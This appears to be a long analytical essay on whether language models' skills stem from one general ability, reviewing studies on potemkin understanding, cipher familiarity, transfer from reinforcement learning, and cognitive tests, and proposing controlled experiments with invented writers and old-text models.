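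A short exam relies on the same inference. Suppose 60% of students understand a concept. They define it correctly 95% of the time and apply it correctly 90% of the time, while the other students do so 10% and 20% of the time. A random student has a 62% chance of applying the concept correctly. If the student has just defined it correctly, the chance rises to 85%, because few students can define a concept they don't understand. But a system that has read thousands of definitions might give a correct one 95% of the time whether or not it can use the concept. If its chance of applying the concept correctly also started at 62%, a correct definition would leave it at 62%.

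### What people expect after seeing one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalize from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

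For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Given one pair that had done so and one that had not, BERT chose correctly 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time. So people generalize in fairly consistent ways. They also seem to learn more from failure, since BERT predicted a 46% chance that they would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

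Models do not always fit these expectations. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of their extra income people would spend in an economics problem, but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. In another case, three friends swapped positions during a soccer match. The model correctly named Claire's final position, but failed when a nearly identical question asked for Alice's. (With only three positions to choose from, the first answer may have been a lucky guess.)

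A model can become less useful by learning more if people then trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who understands the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. The same person may trust the second model with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time.

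Vafa and colleagues also tested eight models against people's expectations, which they estimated with BERT. GPT-4 fit those expectations best when trusting a wrong answer counted as much as rejecting a right one, but worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With such a lopsided weighting, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted it on the questions it got wrong. People were about equally bad at foreseeing the mistakes of weak and strong models. Judging from the scores, they gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of getting those questions right, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. The test also used only 500 random pairs of questions, most of them probably unrelated.

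### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions can be enough to test a person. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a good exam rules each of them out. Someone might think the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, or that any three-line poem counts. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku exposes both mistakes.

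In general, let F be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, and f* the correct one. A set of questions S is sufficient if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone. It works for language models only if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do. A model that followed the 5-7-5 rule except in poems about the sea would pass the haiku test and still misunderstand the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

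To find out how common it is, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether an example fit, produce a new example, or edit one so that it fit or stopped fitting. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

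The table gives the average error rates of the seven models. Guessing would produce 50% errors in the first column.

| Subject | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The paper reports an overall error rate of 55% for judging examples because it doubles the errors on that task, so that guessing gives a rate of 100%. The actual error rate was about 28%.

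*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects to the doubling and to the lack of a human comparison. Students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so it is doubtful that a correct definition proves understanding even in people. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors.

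How many fewer probably depends on the task. In game theory, the models had to construct payoff tables to exact specifications, such as a three-by-three table with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes that no player can improve on without making another worse off). Many people who can define Pareto optimality would probably fail at that too. In psychology, the models had to spot biases in posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

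Also, only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to show whether models apply a concept better when they can define it. The results show that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but the two could still be correlated.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter exam that also required correct judgments about several examples. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. But a model with 90% accuracy would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

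A further test did not need human graders. A model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its output was an example. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted 11% of the time. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time, but those of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. People who misunderstand a concept usually misunderstand it consistently, so GPT-4o's conflicting answers are better evidence than its mistakes that its errors differ from those people usually make.

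Reasoning models did not have the same advantage when models wrote new exam questions, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Some of the answers contained a subtle error that the model had been told to add, and a person might also miss it.

### When the same procedure works only on familiar text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks and answers that are common in that text. The model might therefore succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one, even when both require the same procedure.

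"Embers of Autoregression" tested this with shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers it. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx". Anyone who can decode one can decode the other. But the shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as the shift of 12, because internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

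GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, but failed when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

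The probability of the answer matters too. On one simple cipher, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A perfect decoder would be unaffected, but an imperfect one can improve its guesses by favoring plausible sentences:

P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence).

Suppose the right sentence fits the cipher text 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as likely to appear in ordinary writing. The decoder will then rate the wrong sentence 5 times as likely as the right one. This would explain why GPT-4's wrong answer was fluent English instead of a string of misspelled words.

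These scores show that two tasks can be equivalent for a person and very different for a model. They don't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because McCoy and colleagues tested 2023 models and chose tasks they expected those models to fail.

A later paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), examines whether reasoning step by step removes the effect. It points out that ciphers make it possible to separate how hard a task is from how common it is. If a model counts back through the alphabet with a 1% chance of error at each step, it will get 99% of letters right with a shift of 1 and 89% with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 should be slightly harder, so if the model does better at 13 than at 12, familiarity must be helping. The paper finds signs of both memorization and genuine but error-prone reasoning.

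In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the earlier tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, so training in reasoning seems to have made the model rely more on a general procedure. But it was still more accurate when the task or answer was more probable in text.

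Better instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that works out a strategy for a task and turns it into instructions. The method improved decoding most on uncommon shifts, including in weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its low setting. Some of the earlier failures therefore occurred because the models didn't use a suitable procedure, rather than because they couldn't carry one out. But with a shift of 10, the instructions helped Llama 3.1 405B and hurt GPT-4o, which often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet.

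### Copying a stronger model's answers

We also judge ability by how clearly and fluently someone writes, which a model can acquire by copying. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate the answers of stronger commercial ones such as ChatGPT. These models picked up the stronger model's style and became better at following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, programming and problem-solving. Paid raters had trouble detecting these differences.

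This is a problem for a simple version of the writer-inheritance explanation, because the stronger model was better at both writing and reasoning, yet imitating it passed on mainly its writing ability. The paper concludes that developers would gain more from a better pretrained model than from more imitation. It remains open whether pretraining, which imitates human text for much longer, can pass on both abilities.

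The content of the copied text may also matter. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, the mathematics models trained on a stronger reasoning model's output kept their lead even after every model had been trained for the test. A plausible reason is that a worked solution includes the intermediate steps, each easier to learn than the jump from question to answer. But Wang and Heckel designed their comparison to measure familiarity with tests, so it is only indirect evidence that copying reasoning transfers skill.

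### Human-like effects with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 standard psychology tasks, rewritten as text. The conditions that were harder for people were often harder for models too, but the size of the gap between conditions could be very different.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits in order | 33% correct | 75% correct |
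| Repeating three digits backward | 96% correct | 61% correct |
| Naming a color when the word matches it | 98% correct | 93% correct |
| Naming a color when the word is a different color | 93% correct | 56% correct |
| Reporting a match with the letter two places back when there is none | 7% of ordinary letters | 33% of ordinary letters |

Reversing digits is harder than repeating them for both people and models. But almost anyone who can repeat nine digits can reverse three, while a model that can repeat nine may not be able to. Memorizing a word list gave a similar result. On the first attempt, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on average and people recalled 7.2. When given category cues, though, the models also listed about 19 words that were not on the list, while people listed about one.

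The text format explains part of this. As in the Wechsler study, the models could look back at the digits and words, and no people took the same text versions. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models, and only three of the 54 reasoned at length before answering. Only those three beat people at telling true matches from lures in the letter-matching task, even though each had at most 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore a poor guide to the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

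Hou and colleagues also measured whether models that do well on one task do well on a related one. Digit repetition and letter matching both test working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Their scores correlated at 0.32 across people and 0.08 across models. Digit repetition and color naming, which psychologists assign to different abilities, correlated at 0.06 across people and 0.44 across models. Across all 13 tasks, grouping them by the human ability they are meant to test did not reliably improve predictions of a model's scores, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. So tasks whose scores correlate in people may not be the ones whose scores correlate in models. The evidence for a difference is uncertain, because the overall grouping in people and models was compared on only five of the tasks, and the confidence interval for the difference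 included zero.

The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance across the 13 tasks, so the average correlation between tasks was at most 0.34, far below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found between academic tests. The component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

### Can a model's confidence replace the inference?

If we can't predict from one right answer where else a model will succeed, we could ask it to rate its confidence in each answer. Hou and colleagues tested this with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers. The models were right 66% of the time, but their average confidence was 86%. The gap was smaller for people, who were right 72% of the time and reported an average confidence of 79%.

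Overconfidence would matter less if models were more confident when they were right. A random right answer received a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one 71% of the time for people and 57% of the time for models, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence carried no information about whether an answer was right.

The probabilities that models assigned to the two answers predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. Across the 48 models for which it could be calculated, the same figure was 70.5%, close to the human level. Most of these models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but their stated confidence reflected little of it.

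In another task, models classified strings of letters and placed a low or high wager on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always chose the same wager. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues labeled the wagers A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models kept choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time. Their wagers mostly reflected a preference for a label, so they are a poor measure of the models' confidence.

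Stated confidence was more informative in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap between models and people was 2.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Four of those nine still placed the same wager every time.

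## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Correlations between abilities across finished models fit more than one explanation, because developers vary model size, training text and later training together. An experiment can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. The table shows what five experiments should find if models' skills depend on one underlying ability (shared ability), if developers pay to train each skill separately (parallel training), or if the correlation comes from the people who wrote the text (writer inheritance). Verbal skill here means comprehension in some tests and quality of expression in others.

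| Experiment | Shared ability | Parallel training | Writer inheritance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train one skill, measure the others | The others improve too | Only the trained skill improves | No clear prediction | Run often within reasoning, rarely with prose |
| Test one model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Prose improves along with reasoning | Prose stays the same or gets worse | Signs of a good writer affect reasoning most before this training | Run for reasoning; a proposal for signs of a good writer |
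| Train small models on text by invented writers | The writers' correlation makes no difference | The writers' correlation makes no difference | The model's link follows the writers' correlation | Proposal |
| Remove one kind of text | Other skills decline too | Only the skill which that text teaches declines | The link survives if the remaining writers still show it | Run for text after a given year; otherwise a proposal |
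| Use a test that no developer prepared for | Models with higher general scores do better | General scores predict little | No clear prediction | Mostly a proposal |

### Training one skill and measuring the others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Some copies imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers and no solutions to imitate.

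Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. Its score on a 2024 high-school competition rose from 13% to 52% with the better kind of imitation and to 56% with reinforcement learning. But imitation lowered its score for following precise instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning barely changed it, at 70%. More than 20 published models showed a similar difference between the two methods.

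A request for a resignation email shows how imitation can do this. Reinforcement learning changed the model's preferences at only 14 words of its response, while imitation changed them at 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", as if the model were still checking a calculation.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with the same Qwen model and problems from the same collection. They also trained Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was already an assistant. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

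| Test | Qwen, 2025 study | Qwen, 2026 study | Gemma, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
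| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Comprehension, the closest of these to verbal skill, improved in all three cases. But the starting scores near 10% are suspiciously low, since a model that can solve most of a set of hard mathematics problems can surely find a name in a paragraph. CoQA measures how many words a response shares with a short reference answer, so a pretrained model that answers correctly and then keeps writing gets a low score. Mathematics training may have taught the model to stop after answering, in which case the improvement would not be good evidence for a shared ability.

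The planning scores support this suspicion. The same untrained model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran or scored the test. After training, the two scores were almost identical.

Some of the losses may also reflect the format of the test rather than ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing should get about half of them right, yet the Qwen model scored well below that even before training. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples from another test, the trained model made the right request to a software tool but failed because it then invented further exchanges and repeated the request. To separate ability from format, researchers could give every version the same short practice on each test before scoring it, as in the train-before-test method.

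Gemma is a poor test of transfer, because its mathematics score rose by only two points. There was hardly any improvement to carry over.

Other experiments found that transfer between subjects can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning in any of four subjects raised a smaller Qwen model's mathematics score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in those subjects. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming did little for their choices in mathematics. If a single ability limited performance in every subject, transfer between two subjects should be about equally strong in both directions. Noisier rewards in programming could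 explain some of the asymmetry, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, reports transfer between professions. After an open model was trained on tasks in law, consulting and corporate finance, its largest gain on a test of professional reasoning was in medicine, apparently because its answers left out fewer details. Its scores on two hard tests of general knowledge and science stayed flat. This suggests that the model learned a work habit useful in several professions, which is narrower than a general ability. Robinson works for Mercor, a company that sells training data, so the result needs independent confirmation.

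None of these experiments trained a model to write better and then tested its reasoning. A full test would start with four copies of one pretrained model, train one further on prose, one on mathematics and one on both, and leave the fourth unchanged. Expert readers would judge the prose without knowing which copy wrote it, and every copy would take the same reasoning tests. If the shared-ability explanation is right, the copy trained only on prose should reason better than the unchanged copy. The researchers who trained copies of GPT-4o to imitate novelists could have made a first attempt with little extra work by also giving those copies a mathematics test.

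### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself keeps the pretraining text and the size constant, so any change must come from the later training. For prose, *RLMR* (2025) comes closest to the comparison we need. It trained models for creative writing and found that rewarding only checkable requirements severely harmed writing quality, while rewarding only quality improved the writing but made the models worse at meeting the requirements. The parallel-training explanation predicts this pattern. But the requirements concerned the writing task itself, so the result doesn't show how training in mathematics affects prose.

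Cheng and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes the Qwen model's reasoning. They compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after on each of 240 questions, and used another model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the earlier answers to the same question. The model may already have used these methods before training, but too rarely for them to appear in the sample. A method used 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 answers.

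Cheng and colleagues explain transfer as a change in which methods the model prefers. For a single training problem x and a new problem x′, their formula is

new share of method z on x′ ∝ old share on x′ × (new share on x / old share on x)^c,

where c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. Suppose the model uses methods A and B equally often on a new problem, and mathematics training has raised the ratio of A to B ninefold. If c is 0.5, the ratio on the new problem triples, so the model now uses A 75% of the time. If only A works there, its success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If only B works, it falls to 25%.

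Training in one skill can therefore help or harm another without changing any general ability. This resembles Thomson's sampling model of human intelligence, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. Positive transfer between two tasks shows that they have something in common, but only transfer to many dissimilar tasks would suggest a single ability.

The same study found that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the test. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen model solved 90% of one year's competition problems and the trained model 83%. On the next year's competition, the figures were 77% and 83%. Each competition has 30 problems, so each difference is only two problems. On BoxNet, a planning task on which the untrained model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved rose from 34% to 51% with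 training.

To test writer inheritance, researchers could compare how well a model reasons after polished and clumsy passages at each stage of training. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,560 attempts per condition, each on a different problem. Using the same problems in both conditions would reduce this number.

### Writers whose skills the researcher controls

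The cleanest test of writer inheritance would use invented writers, because researchers can control how strongly verbal skill and reasoning correlate among them, which they can't do for the people who wrote the web. The design below is a proposal. It could build on the simulated experts that Abreu and colleagues created as a testbed for further research, but it would need writers with two skills that vary separately.

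Each of 10,000 writers gets a verbal level V and a reasoning level R, both in standard deviations from the average. To give the levels a correlation of ρ, the program draws two unrelated random numbers a and b from a bell curve and sets

V = a and R = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) × b.

The writers use an invented language whose grammar rules include matching a verb's ending to a noun several words earlier. Writers with a higher V break the rules less often. Each document has a passage that shows the writer's grammar, followed by problems and the writer's answers. The problems are chains of small calculations, and writers with a higher R can solve longer chains. The documents don't name their writers, so a model has to infer the writer's skill from the passage.

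The experiment would use three collections of text, in which good grammar and good reasoning have correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. All three would contain the same passages and the same answered problems, joined in different combinations. Every model would therefore be trained on the same amount of good grammar and good reasoning, and only the pairing would differ. The researchers would train at least five small models on each collection, from different random starting points, to measure how much results vary by chance.

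The test puts the same new problem after a passage with excellent grammar and after one with poor grammar. Suppose an average writer solves half the problems, and in general a writer solves the share Φ(R), the proportion of a bell curve that lies below R. If the passage reveals V perfectly, a model that has learned the pattern should give the right answer a probability of

Φ(ρV / √(2 − ρ²)).

| Correlation among the writers | Right answer after grammar at +2 | Right answer after grammar at −2 |
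|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

Real passages reveal V imperfectly, so the measured gaps would be smaller. If the gap stayed near zero in all three collections, the models would not be inheriting the correlation. The researchers should measure the gap at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature can hide it.

A large enough model with enough training would have to learn the pattern, because using it reduces prediction error. The open questions are how much text this takes, and whether a model still learns the pattern when the correlation is weak and the problems are hard. The experiment also needs problems hard enough that answering correctly requires skill, unlike those in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented authors.

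The same set-up can test the other two explanations if the researchers also vary the size of the models and the amount of each kind of text. If larger models trained on the collection with a correlation of 0 are better at both grammar and problems, the skills correlate across models even though they are uncorrelated among the writers. The researchers could then add text that teaches only grammar while keeping the number of problems fixed. Problem-solving should also improve under the shared-ability explanation, but not under the parallel-training explanation.

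A positive result would show that writer inheritance can happen, but not that it does in commercial models. The style of human writing is a much noisier sign of reasoning than broken grammar rules are in an invented language.

### Taking text away

Removing text is a more realistic experiment, because the remaining writers are still people. The most drastic version removes everything after a certain year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Researchers can download both models from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, which offers the twin specifically for controlled comparisons.

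The two models performed similarly at understanding language and at numeracy. Talkie was well behind on knowledge and far behind at programming. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Changing the training text therefore lowered some skills much more than others, as the parallel-training explanation predicts. Basic verbal and numerical skills also don't depend on web text, since Talkie learned them without it.

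Scanning errors complicate the comparison, because some of talkie's weaknesses may come from damaged text rather than from what people wrote about before 1931. When Levine and colleagues trained models on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Another problem is that later text gets into the training data, for example through modern introductions and footnotes. Talkie can correctly name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered the training text more strictly for their 7-billion-parameter model. Even the conversations used to train it as an assistant took their answers from old documents.

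Period text can also improve style without improving knowledge. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On tasks that involved writing to a specification, the assistant version of talkie scored 33, compared with 20 for an older Qwen model more than five times its size. On knowledge, talkie scored 23 and the Qwen model 50. The strongest modern models beat both of them on both measures, so period text gave talkie a writing advantage only over a moderately good model.

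Nobody seems to have used these models to test writer inheritance, though it would be easy. If talkie and its twin both reason better after a polished passage than after a clumsy one, the link between writing quality and reasoning probably comes from human writing in general. If only the twin does, the link may come from something specific to the web, such as the mixture of textbooks and careless forum posts.

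Removing text by subject would separate the explanations better. A researcher would make four versions of one large collection, all the same length: one without mathematics and programming, one without fiction and essays, one without a random selection of documents, and one with everything in its original proportions. The random removal checks whether the procedure itself has any effect. If removing fiction and essays harms reasoning, or removing mathematics harms prose, the skills are not being learned separately. Mathematics textbooks also contain much clear prose, so the researcher would have to replace them with equally well-written text on other subjects. Otherwise, a decline in prose could simply reflect the loss of good writing.

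### Tests that no developer prepared for

Secret training data is one obstacle to the unusual test that Epoch AI's Greg Burnham has proposed. Another is that, even with all the data, it would be hard to say what counts as new. A puzzle can have rules that nobody has written down before and still consist of familiar steps. Similarly, examples of decoding a cipher with a shift of 12 were rare online, but models had seen many other shifts.

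A skill can also be missing from one stage of training but covered in another. The tasks Robinson used didn't include medicine, but the model's pretraining data almost certainly did. The model's improvement in medicine shows that the later training transferred, not that the model could handle a field absent from all its training.

Models trained only on old text allow a better test on new tasks, since nobody wrote Python before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller old-text models a few example programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each task. The models succeeded much less often than models trained on web text, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes text by moving letters five places forward, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus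 sign to a minus sign.

Success rates rose slowly but steadily with the amount of computation used in training. More training on old books apparently made the models better at a task that never appears in those books. This is some of the best available evidence for a shared ability, though the programs are so simple that the models may only have become better at copying a pattern. There is also evidence that later facts leaked into talkie's text, so we can't rule out that some programming text did too, though this is unlikely.

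A fair version for current models would need many invented tasks, since any one of them may be familiar. The researchers should write the tasks privately and publish all the results, including those for tasks on which the models do as well as expected. They should start with models whose complete training text is public, so they can search it for similar tasks. Published tasks soon end up in training text, so each set can be used only once.

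### How many models, and which ones?

The comparisons across models also need enough models. Ronald Fisher's method for calculating the uncertainty of a correlation r first converts it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which varies with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent cases. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.243, or 0.074 to 1.025. Converting the ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives correlations of 0.07 and 0.77. The result fits almost no relation, the usual human relation and a much stronger one.

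| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

If the true correlation between verbal skill and reasoning in models is 0.7, researchers would need about 57 independent models to have an 80% chance of showing that it differs from the human value of 0.45, even if we treat the human value as exact.

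Models from one family are not independent, because they share a developer, a design and most of their training text. *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma, 2024) lists results for 25 models on tests that include grammar and a written version of a pattern puzzle. Eight of the models are different sizes of Pythia, and their grammar and puzzle scores correlate at 0.96. Without the two smallest, which do badly on both tests, the correlation drops to 0.61.

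Six pretrained models in the same list have about 7 billion parameters and come from different families. Among them the correlation is only 0.36, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.91. These six are a fairer comparison than the eight Pythia models, which mainly show that both skills improve with size, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

A rough formula gives the number of independent models to which a sample of n is equivalent:

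n / [1 + (m − 1) × s₁ × s₂],

where m is the number of models per family, and s₁ and s₂ are the correlations between members of a family on the two tests. If 20 models come from four families of five, and both correlations are 0.8, the sample is worth about six independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 then runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9.

Models with different names aren't necessarily independent either. Developers often train a small model on the output or judgments of a larger one, a process called distillation. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models answered programming or science questions and learned from a teacher model's assessment of their answers. They also improved at mathematics, which they hadn't practiced. The choice of teacher generally mattered more than the subject of the questions. Models from different companies may therefore resemble each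 other in many skills if they had the same teacher. Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern models are related through distillation or through the web. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing one model from each known family, and by analyzing differences within families separately from differences between them.

The models should also be similar in size and release date, so that general progress doesn't create the correlation. Comparing the result with the human one requires people and models to answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the people should represent the public rather than a selected group.

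The questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. If the best models would get between 98% and 99.5% of the questions right in the long run, their scores on a 100-question test will vary by about one question through luck alone, nearly as much as the models really differ. Questions that are too hard cause the same problem. On a set of hard school science questions, mostly with four choices each, the three smallest old-text models that Luo and colleagues tested scored 22 to 24%, slightly below what guessing would give, so the differences between their scores don't measure reasoning.

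Small models trained for the experiment avoid many of these difficulties. A researcher can choose each model's text, size and random starting point, train 60 of them without a common teacher model, and vary the training for each skill independently. However, these models may never reason at the level where the question is most interesting.
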